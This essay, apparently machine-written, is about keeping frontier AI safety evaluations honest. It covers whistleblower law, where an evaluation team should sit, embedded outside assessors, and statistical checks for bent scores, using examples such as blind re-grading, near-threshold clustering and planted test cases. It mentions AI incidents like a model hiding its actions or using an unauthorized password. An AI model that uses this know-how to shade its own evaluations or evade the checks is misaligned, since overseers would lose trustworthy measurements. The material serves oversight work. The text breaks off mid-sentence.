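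SB 53's weakness is in what it counts as a protected report. Suppose an evaluator reports a hacking score of 34, over the company's threshold of 33. The company delays the launch and strengthens the safeguards, but then passes the evaluator over for promotion because of the report. Since the company responded properly to the result, the evaluator may never have believed that it was breaking the law or putting the public in substantial danger, so SB 53 might not protect them.

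The evaluator would be in a stronger legal position if a manager had ordered them to report 31 instead. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An evaluator who reasonably believed that the false score would lead to a violation of either rule could report it with legal protection.

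Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates address a problem found at Boeing, where employees often never learned what had happened to their reports. Anonymity is harder to guarantee in a small team. If only four people have seen a transcript, a manager who reads a complaint about it can guess who wrote it, so the investigator may need to describe the problem without mentioning the transcript.

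A company can close the main gap in its employment contracts by promising not to penalize anyone for reporting an evaluation result, incident classification or safety concern in good faith, whether or not SB 53 covers the report. The contract should name pay, promotion, assignments and layoff rankings, and use the same burden of proof as the law. It should also let the employee take a dispute to an outside arbitrator whom both sides accept. If only the company could interpret the promise, the evaluator would have to depend on the people who broke it.

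## Choosing where the measurement team sits

A contract can protect an evaluator from a vindictive manager, but the company still has to choose who manages the measurement team, sets its budget, gives it computing power and unreleased models to test, and receives its results. A company can place the team inside a product group, in a safety department under the chief executive, or in an internal audit function that answers to the board. It can also bring in people from another organization to work inside the company.

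### Four arrangements compared

| Where the team sits | Who sets its budget and pay | Who controls its access | Who could change a result | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product group | The product leader | The product leader | The product leader | Willingness to report bad news |
| Safety department | The head of safety and the chief executive | Product and research leaders, unless the chief executive steps in | The chief executive | Speed, and some knowledge of the product |
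| Internal audit | A board committee | The board committee, which can open any record | The board committee | Speed and technical knowledge |
| Outside organization | The outsiders' own employer | The company, by contract | The outsiders' employer, though the company may hide parts | Influence on daily decisions |

Executives are responsible for the company, so they need the power to release a model despite a bad score, but they should not be able to change the score. If the report still shows a score of 34 against a threshold of 33, the board can later ask why the company released the model.

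Evaluators in a product group learn about a new tool as soon as it works and can ask the engineer who built it how to get the most out of it, so they are likely to elicit the model's capabilities well. Engineers also tend to act on faults that a trusted colleague finds. The group wants to know about most faults while it is building the model, but this changes near the launch, when the leader who sets the evaluators' pay can settle a dispute over an odd result before anyone else hears of it.

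A separate safety department takes this power away from the product leader. Its evaluators have to request models, documents and help from engineers who have their own deadlines, and these requests could easily take up several days of a two-week test. The evaluators still attend the meetings where executives decide on a release. But the chief executive controls the department's budget and has often promised the launch to customers or investors.

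Internal auditors normally check how other people measured a model's abilities, since few of them could bring out the full abilities of a new model themselves. A thorough audit might take two months, so it can show that earlier tests were weak but can rarely stop an imminent launch. Engineers may also tell an auditor less than they would tell a colleague.

People from an outside organization keep their jobs even if the company dislikes their findings, and they can compare its methods with those of its rivals. But they need weeks to learn the internal systems, and the company decides what they may see and whether they may come back.

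Moving a team away from the product makes it more candid but less well informed. Suppose evaluators inside a product group would notice 80 of 100 serious faults and report 60% of those, or 48 faults. A separate team that noticed only 60 but reported 90% of them would report 54. If the separate team noticed only 50, it would report 45, and the company would have done better to leave the evaluators where they were. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for an AI company, but they show that moving the team helps only if the product group still has to answer its questions.

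A company can also use both teams. If the separate team found and reported 54% of the 52 faults that the product group's evaluators had left out, the total number reported would rise to about 76. That figure is optimistic, because the two teams would probably miss many of the same faults.

### Rules for separation in other fields

Several industries have written rules about where the people who check the work should sit, usually after a failure. Before a company gives a new drug to people, laboratories test its safety in animals. In the 1970s, US investigators found careless and falsified work at some of these laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules that include 21 CFR 58.35, which requires every laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. For any given study, this unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and carry it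 out (text from FindLaw).

The unit's staff inspect the work while it is going on rather than repeating the experiment. They report problems to the study's director and to management, and check that the final report matches the raw data. They then sign a statement listing their inspection dates. The separation applies study by study, so someone may run one study and inspect another. A small AI company could copy this cheaply by having the evaluator of one model inspect the evaluation of another.

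The laboratory's management is in charge of both the unit and the scientists, so it could ignore the unit. FDA inspectors therefore look for evidence that management passes on the unit's criticisms and that someone acts on them. They don't routinely ask to read the criticisms, so the unit can write frankly.

eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* sets a stricter rule for drug factories, giving the unit authority to approve or reject a drug's components, its containers and the finished drug. Nobody can ignore a team with a veto, but a veto works best where staff can compare the product with a written specification. An AI evaluator with a veto would face even more pressure over a borderline result, so it seems better to leave the release decision with executives while thresholds remain vague.

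Appendix B of 10 CFR 50, the rule for nuclear plants, focuses on pressures that might push checkers towards approval. NRC (2009), a set of training slides from the US nuclear regulator, quotes the rule's requirement that quality assurance staff report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The rule allows various organizational structures, provided that these staff have real authority and that whoever is responsible for quality assurance at a site can go directly to senior management.

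An AI company could apply the nuclear rule by asking whether anyone responsible for a launch date or a product budget can cut an evaluation short. A measurement team in a product group would fail that test. A team in a safety department might pass it most of the time, but no department under the chief executive is fully independent of launch dates and budgets, because the chief executive is responsible for all of them.

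NASA tried a more complete separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had damaged the shuttle's wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, and could waive requirements it couldn't meet. The safety staff depended on the programme for money.

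The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Within a few years, NASA moved the authority into the engineering departments of its field centres, closer to the work. NASA's rules still require these engineers to be funded separately from the programmes they check, and allow an engineer who disagrees with a programme manager to appeal as far as the head of NASA.

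Distance from the programme had also been part of the earlier trouble. The board noted that safety staff often had to argue in meetings where the programme's side had more information and better analysis. More independence alone would not have fixed that, because the safety staff also needed their own engineers and data.

### What happened when banks separated their analysts

None of these rules came with a test of whether separation makes judgments more accurate, but the history of stock analysts provides one. During the late 1990s boom, investment banks sold shares for companies while their own analysts recommended those companies to investors. New industry-wide rules began to take effect in 2002. In April 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in a settlement with US regulators, and two more joined the settlement in 2004.

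The settlement gave analysts and investment bankers separate reporting lines. Senior management had to set the research budget without advice from the bankers, who could no longer influence analysts' pay or reviews. Both departments stayed within the same bank, so the reform resembles moving evaluators from a product group to a safety department.

Brad Barber and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, found that the share of analysts' ratings that were "buy" fell from about three quarters in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003. But stock prices also collapsed in those years, and most of the fall in "buy" ratings came before the settlement.

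*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts whose bank did business with a company against those whose bank did not. Before the reforms, analysts with a business tie were more likely to issue optimistic recommendations. Afterwards the tie made no difference to optimism, but these analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

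The reforms also made recommendations less informative overall, judging by how share prices reacted. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many banks also replaced a scale of five ratings with one of three, which may partly explain the overall decline. Similarly, a separated AI evaluation team could stop calling doubtful models safe but hesitate to call any of them dangerous. Executives would then receive many reports with the conclusion "we cannot rule it out", which is honest but hard to act on.

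The industry-wide rules seem to have reduced bias less than the settlement did. Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, found that bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed the settlement. At banks subject only to the industry-wide rules, analysts still favoured their bank's clients. The settlement's stricter separation may explain the difference. But the banks that signed had also paid large fines and knew that regulators were watching them, so their analysts may simply have been more afraid.

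In 2012 the US Congress let analysts take a larger part in share offerings by smaller companies, without relaxing the limits on how banks paid them. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) reports that those analysts then published more optimistic and less accurate research. The E-Settle experiment on getting to know a client had been too small to give a clear answer, but this study suggests that working closely with a client affects analysts' research even when pay rules stay the same. Evaluators still have to talk to the engineers who built a model, but they can stay out of the meetings that plan its launch.

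### Auditors who rated the risk lower for the board

The usual advice in auditing is that internal auditors should report to a committee of the board, which goes further than the analyst reforms. Carolyn Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose (2010) tested this advice in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*. They asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. Some expected to report to the board's audit committee and others to management.

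The auditors who expected to report to the committee rated the risk of fraud lower. They also saw more danger to themselves in reporting a high risk, and the researchers attribute the lower ratings to this fear. The fear is understandable, because a suspicion that a manager would just discuss with the auditor may lead the board to investigate. The auditor then has to keep working with the executives embarrassed by the report.

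This is one experiment with a made-up company, and it can't show which group's ratings were more accurate. Auditors might feel safer with a real committee that had supported them before. Still, the experiment is a warning to any AI company that gives its evaluators a direct line to the board but leaves their pay and promotion with management. Those evaluators would take a larger risk each time they reported a bad result, with no more protection than before. Wells Fargo had a similar weakness, since the retail bank's risk officer had a dotted line to the company's chief risk officer but still answered to the head of the retail bank.

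A company can make reports to the board feel less like accusations by making them routine. If the board's committee receives every evaluation result, good or bad, on a fixed date and in the same format, nobody has to decide to send it a bad one. The committee can also take over decisions about the team leader's pay and dismissal.

### Internal audit at an AI company

Jonas Schuett applied the auditing model to AI in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). The paper starts from a common scheme in which the people who run a business manage its everyday risks, specialist teams advise and monitor them, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. In an AI company, the evaluators would be among the specialists. Internal auditors would check whether the evaluators' tests could detect a dangerous model, but they wouldn't replace those tests.

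Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The argument is based mostly on practice in other industries, since AI companies had little experience with such audits. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on their skill.

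Finding auditors with the right skills may be the hardest problem. An auditor with a background in accounting can check that a team ran the four tests it had planned, but probably can't tell whether poor instructions made the model look weak. An AI company would need to hire former evaluators as auditors or borrow them from outside. It would also have to make sure they use their independence. Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department, yet the regulator fined two of the department's leaders over the sales scandal.

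The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already includes much of Schuett's proposal. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Someone such as a head of internal audit must provide the assurance, with help from outsiders where appropriate. The company must also give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

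The code comes close to addressing staff pay when it lists suitable incentives as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Other signs are that the staff who assess risks have enough independence to judge without bias and avoid being drawn into excessive risk-taking, and that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. But the code doesn't specify how much independence is enough. It doesn't forbid paying evaluators in shares, and a company may put them under a product leader if it can defend the choice.

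OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models. The code's vagueness can still help a head of evaluation who wants a separate budget at a company that has signed, because he or she can ask the company's lawyers how they would explain the present arrangement to the Commission.

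### Reporting lines at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's evaluation leaders answered to the head of safety in August 2026, weeks after reports that an executive who also ran research would take over that role. OpenAI had reorganized its safety work before, disbanding its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. Anyone who relies on a company's organization chart should therefore check its date.

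The Superalignment team, which researched how to control future models, also shows why control of computing power matters as much as control of salaries. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and its former co-lead, Jan Leike, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. An evaluation team in the same position would have to cut its elicitation short.

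Anthropic's risk assessments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company gave the second role to Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as those who could veto a major advance in capability. The two executives know the models well and have the authority to stop a launch. But they also lead the company's research and business, so this arrangement would fail the nuclear industry's test of independence from cost and schedule.

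Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team criticizes its colleagues' work. In 2025 it wrote an internal review of a company report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic showed the unredacted draft of that review to METR, which was preparing its own. The team resembles a laboratory's quality assurance unit, and letting an outsider read its criticism is a useful addition. However, its members still depend on the same executives as the people they criticize.

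### Outsiders with access to the inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The company was also using the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

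Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

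OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms of three arrangements show how much the meaning of "embedded" can vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected tests |
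| What the company can keep out of a report | Sensitive information in fixed categories | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which Apollo considers essential.

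Limits on talking to employees matter most when assessors want to know whether staff feel pressure. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. An evaluator who thinks a manager distorted a result is unlikely to want the company told before they speak to Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

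Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes the assessment better suited to facts that leave a record, such as the number of test runs, than to a manager's remark in a corridor.

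### How much a redaction can hide

A right to redact can sound narrow and still remove most of the evidence on a particular subject. Anthropic justified the redactions in METR's November assessment by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. The assessment was about what makes development faster, so much of the best evidence fit that description.

METR could at least disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's assessment earlier in the year of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR's reports can be fairly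 open or heavily redacted, depending on the subject and the contract.

Companies may also limit when outside assessors can publish. In September OpenAI released principles for them that include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay can keep attackers from learning about a security hole before it is fixed, but if the company can delay any unwelcome finding, customers may read about a model's faults months after they started using it. A contract could allow a delay only for findings that an attacker could exploit, with a fixed limit such as 45 days.

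Transluce will privately give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access directly to that committee. This may be the most useful part of its agreement, because its staff can tell the board about a fault in an unreleased model without fearing for their jobs at OpenAI. The internal auditors in Norman, Rose and Rose's experiment did not have such protection in mind when they lowered their ratings.

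### Whether the outsiders stay independent

Most of these evaluators avoid the simplest conflict of interest, which is taking money from the company they assess. METR takes no payment for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Both still need access to the models, which only the company can give them. Without it, an organization set up to examine the most advanced models would lose much of its purpose.

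Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, firmly concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

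The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right of access, whereas METR needs the company's permission. The point about independence is weaker, because METR publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report while working with the company. One fairly polite criticism doesn't settle the matter, though, since an evaluator that wanted to stay welcome might publish mild criticism and hold back anything worse.

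Legal authority alone would not be enough either. The OCC had examiners working inside Wells Fargo while employees were opening unauthorized accounts, and in a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC concluded that it had missed chances to act. People who spend years in a company's offices may start to see its problems as its managers do. Rotating the outside staff regularly would help, but it would remove people who have just learned how the systems work.

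Goodfire has a closer relationship with OpenAI, the company it assesses. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. But evaluators who know that the company they assess might one day buy their shares are in much the same position as the credit analysts who rated their future employers too generously.

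Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and the organizations that audit them, in both directions. OpenAI's protocol also covers waiting periods and the disclosure of conflicts. A one-year waiting period would be a reasonable start for anyone who signs a report, though it would make recruitment harder in a field with few experts.

### Audits that a company cannot cancel

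Illinois has gone further than these voluntary arrangements. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, and a company that dislikes its auditor's report will still need another audit the following year.

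However, it could look for a more agreeable auditor, as the plants in Gujarat could before the reform. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects US accounting firms. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing, but the proposals would also restrict such organizations.

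An annual audit will also give less assurance than the word "audit" suggests. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor in 2028 will probably be able to confirm that a company ran the tests it described, but may not detect that its evaluators could have tried harder.

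Governments could do some of the work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studies nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and cyber security. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking was expensive. All four conditions apply to tests of dangerous AI abilities, so the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in those tests and leave more routine audits to private firms. It estimates that a large country might need hundreds of staff. The paper describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the auditing works. Anthropic has set December 15, 2026 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

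### Dividing the work

A company with a few dozen evaluators can split its tests between product groups and a safety department. Product groups can keep the tests that help them build a model, because they want accurate results from these. The tests that decide a release, and the classification of incidents, belong in a safety department whose head is not also responsible for research or launch dates. Product engineers should have to answer this department's questions within a set time, perhaps two working days, so that it keeps the knowledge it needs to run useful tests.

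The department's budget should cover computing power as well as salaries, and executives should need the board committee's agreement to cut it during the year. The committee should receive each result at the same time as the chief executive. Two or three internal auditors with evaluation experience could examine a sample of the tests every quarter, and an outside organization could publish what it finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The company should therefore state beforehand which findings will delay a release and who must reply in writing to those that won't.

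A start-up with four evaluators can't build all this, but it can still apply the drug laboratories' rule by having someone who did not work on an evaluation inspect it. It can also send the results to a board member who has no part in running the company. If all four evaluators report to the founder who is selling the product, an outside review of the few tests that a release depends on is probably a better use of money than a new one-person safety department.

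## Checking whether the measurements have been bent

A new board member or head of evaluation may need to know whether last year's safety figures were produced honestly. An investigator with access to the company can learn a lot about this in a few weeks. It is best to start by copying the log of raw events and test runs, before anyone has a reason to alter it. The investigator then samples the log, has other people grade the sample blind, and compares their verdicts with the team's by date and by grader. The investigator also asks staff about pressure and finds out what happened to those who gave unwelcome results.

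### Getting the log and choosing a sample

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence a reviewer could request and rates how confidential each kind is. Organization charts and process documents are easy to share, while evaluation results and system logs are among the most sensitive. The easily shared documents describe how the team is supposed to work, but an investigator needs the logs to see what it did.

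The log of test runs should come from the engineers who run the servers, not from the measurement team. The investigator can check that it is complete by comparing it with the computing bill. If a report describes four runs of a test and the company paid for eleven, someone has to account for the other seven.

Suppose monitoring software flagged 40,000 events in a year and the team opened 300 of them as incidents. Re-grading only those 300 would miss anything that staff had dismissed at a glance. Medical researchers face the same choice. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes trials in which central reviewers checked only the events that hospitals had reported, those events plus a further subset, or every patient. A sensible compromise is to re-grade all 300 incidents and a random 500 of the other 39,700 events.

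If the reviewers find two severe events among those 500, the best estimate for all the unopened events is about 160, though the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 570. Even if they find none, there could still be more than 200. An AI model could read all 39,700 and pass the most suspicious to people. This would probably find more of the severe events, but the company would still need the random sample to estimate the total. The outside estimate of Wells Fargo's undetected accounts also came from searching the bank's raw records.

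### Keeping the reviewers blind

The reviewers should not know the team's verdict, who gave it, or how close a release was. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* that hiding these facts is not enough if someone who knew them wrote the case summary. If an evaluator who called an event minor leaves out of the summary that the model hid its actions, a blind reviewer will probably call the event minor too. Reviewers therefore need the original transcript, after software has removed the dates, model names and verdicts.

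An investigator can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess whether each event happened just before a release. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* suggests that with two groups, assessors should not guess correctly in significantly more than half the cases. With 300 events, half of them from just before a release, more than about 167 correct guesses would suggest that the blinding may have failed.

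Reviewers will sometimes recognize a new model from its style or tools. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of blood transfusions in which every doctor at a hospital knew which treatment its patients received. The researchers stopped counting signs that needed interpretation, such as how badly a patient was vomiting blood, and counted further bleeding only when an internal examination confirmed it. This probably missed a few patients who were too ill to examine. An AI company could similarly ask reviewers only whether the model used a password that nobody had given it, and accept that some worrying events would not be counted.

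In another trial, doctors could order a further procedure on their own if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space around the lung. Below that level, they needed the agreement of a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received. A measurement team could make this a permanent rule, grading the obvious incidents itself and bringing in a blinded colleague for the rest.

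Medical research gives mixed evidence on how much blinding changes results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatments when judging subjective yes-or-no outcomes. On average, the exaggeration would make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 36%. That figure comes from one study, and the plausible range is 4% to 57%. Analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes found that blinding made almost no difference.

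Side effects are probably the closest medical equivalent of AI incidents, and the evidence on them is reassuring. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference, even for subjective harms. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reports the finding in its title for a stroke trial. An investigator should therefore be prepared for the re-grading to find nothing wrong. But a doctor recording side effects may have less to lose than an evaluator before a launch, so the medical results can't replace the re-grading.

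### Testing 25 disagreements

Suppose the team called 18 of its 300 incidents severe, and the blind reviewers called 33 severe, moving 20 incidents up and 5 down.

| | Reviewers: severe | Reviewers: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team: severe | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Team: minor | 20 | 262 | 282 |
| Total | 33 | 267 | 300 |

The 275 incidents on which both groups agree give no information about which group is stricter, so the test uses only the 25 disagreements. If the two groups were equally ready to call an incident severe, each disagreement would be as likely to go up as down, like the toss of a coin. The chance of five or fewer heads in 25 tosses is

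(1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 + 12,650 + 53,130) / 2²⁵ = 68,406 / 33,554,432 ≈ 0.002,

where the six numbers count the ways of getting zero to five heads. The imbalance could have gone in either direction, so the two-sided probability is twice this, or about 0.004.

Statisticians call this the exact version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013) consider it too cautious and prefer a "mid-*p*" version, which gives only half weight to the observed result. Here that version gives 0.0025. The choice makes no difference to a result this clear, but it could matter for one near the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the investigator should choose before seeing the data.

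The size of the gap also matters. The reviewers found 15 more severe incidents than the team did, and the real difference in a group of 300 could plausibly be between about 5 and 25.

The test shows that the two groups applied different standards in practice, but not why. The team may have been protecting a launch, or it may have known that an engineer had given the model permission to do something that looked alarming in the transcript. The reviewers may have read the definition of "severe" more broadly, or been extra careful because they knew they were part of an investigation.

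Careless reviewers could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the team was right about all 300 incidents and the reviewers made random mistakes on 7% of them. The reviewers would move about 20 of the 282 minor incidents up and only about one of the 18 severe incidents down, because there are far more minor ones. To rule this out, the investigator can give the disputed incidents to a second blind panel, mixed in with others so that they don't stand out. If the first panel's mistakes were random, the second would call only one or two of those 20 severe, so carelessness is not the explanation if it calls 15 severe.

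Comparing individual graders can also help, but only if the team assigns incidents by rota. Without a rota, a grader responsible for 12 of the 20 incidents that moved up may be too lenient or may get the hardest cases.

The company should publish both sets of verdicts, which is not yet normal even in medicine. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that only about half of the reports that claimed to use both local and central assessment gave the results of both.

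### Before a release and in quiet weeks

Next, the investigator divides the same 300 incidents by whether they occurred in the four weeks before a release. The investigator has to fix the length of that period in advance, because trying three weeks, then five, then six is like rerunning an evaluation until the score looks right.

| | Four weeks before a release | Quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 150 | 150 |
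| Team called severe | 6 | 12 |
| Reviewers called severe | 20 | 13 |
| Moved up | 15 | 5 |
| Moved down | 1 | 4 |

Before releases, 15 of the 16 disagreements go up, compared with 5 of the 9 in quiet periods. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a probability of about 0.04 for this comparison. This is much weaker evidence than the 0.004 for the whole year, because it depends on how only 25 disagreements divide between two periods.

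The comparison still makes several innocent explanations less likely. If the reviewers were careless, or read the definition more broadly than the team did, they should have moved incidents up at about the same rate all year.

Other differences between the periods could still explain the gap. Staff are busier before a launch and may miss things in the rush. The investigator can check this by looking at incidents from the same weeks that involved older models. If the team graded those normally, haste is a poor explanation. A new model may also behave in ways the definition does not cover. Its behaviour will still be fairly new in the two weeks after release, so if the team's verdicts return to normal as soon as the launch is over, novelty explains less of the gap.

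Even if all these checks point to the launch, they can't distinguish an evaluator who wanted a bonus from one who obeyed a manager.

### Other signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts cluster just below a reporting threshold | Developers deliberately kept the models below it | Whether near misses had more repeat runs |
| Downgrades have no written reasons | Staff settled obvious cases aloud | How blind reviewers grade those cases |
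| Repeat runs are missing from the report | The runs crashed, or staff were testing the setup | Whether the missing runs had higher scores |
| Staff don't report planted test cases | The cases looked fake, or staff had too much work | Whether staff miss more of them before launches |
| Adverse findings fall as a release nears | Engineers fixed the faults | Whether the final model passes the tests that earlier versions failed |

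When scores cluster just below a danger threshold, it is hard to tell whether someone has bent the measurements. Suppose a company sets the threshold for a group of tests at 33, and over two years 14 results were 31 or 32 and only 4 were 33 or 34. If a score were equally likely to land on either side, a split this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. But the developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data to keep the model below 33, which is the kind of precaution the threshold is meant to encourage. Independent re-checks settled whether pollution readings in Gujarat had been bent, and rerunning the tests that produced near misses could do the same here. A single near miss, such as the acceleration of 1.97 that Brinsa reports for Anthropic, does not show clustering.

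The scores of missing runs matter more than how many are missing. If the seven unreported runs averaged 24 and the four reported ones averaged 19, crashes are an unlikely explanation, because they should be about as common in low-scoring runs as in high-scoring ones.

Planted cases are realistic but invented incidents that the investigator adds to the team's queue. Their advantage is that the right answer is known. Suppose staff report nine of ten planted cases in quiet weeks and only five of ten before a launch. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the company would need to plant more cases over a longer period before concluding that the launch affected reporting. Someone outside the team should keep a sealed list of the planted cases so that nobody reports an invented incident to the state of California.

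A company hopes to see adverse findings fall before a release. When they do, the investigator should be able to match each earlier finding to a specific change in the model or its safeguards. If a finding stops appearing without such a change, it deserves a closer look, particularly if the number of tests also fell.

### Asking staff about pressure

Logs rarely record what managers say in informal conversations, so the investigator also has to interview employees. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, want to keep a high income, or worry about their confidentiality agreements. They also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when members shared a reward, and suggest that a rising company valuation could have the same effect. However, employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer things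 they have not told senior management.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% feared blacklisting in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. In a survey of US workers by the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), only 10% said they did not feel comfortable voicing concerns, and another 17% were unsure.

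These surveys can't show whether AI workers are more afraid than others. Someone who kept quiet once, three years ago, counts towards the 82% even if they feel comfortable today. The 82% also includes worries about accuracy that are unrelated to danger, and people who had kept quiet may have been more willing to answer. The figure is useful evidence that some AI workers fear for their shares and reputation, but a poor estimate of how common that fear is on safety teams.

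Questions about specific acts in a fixed period leave less room for interpretation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether their whistleblowing policies covered acts such as pressure to suppress safety concerns and misleading statements to evaluators. A staff survey can be more specific still, and ask whether in the past three months anyone asked the respondent to:

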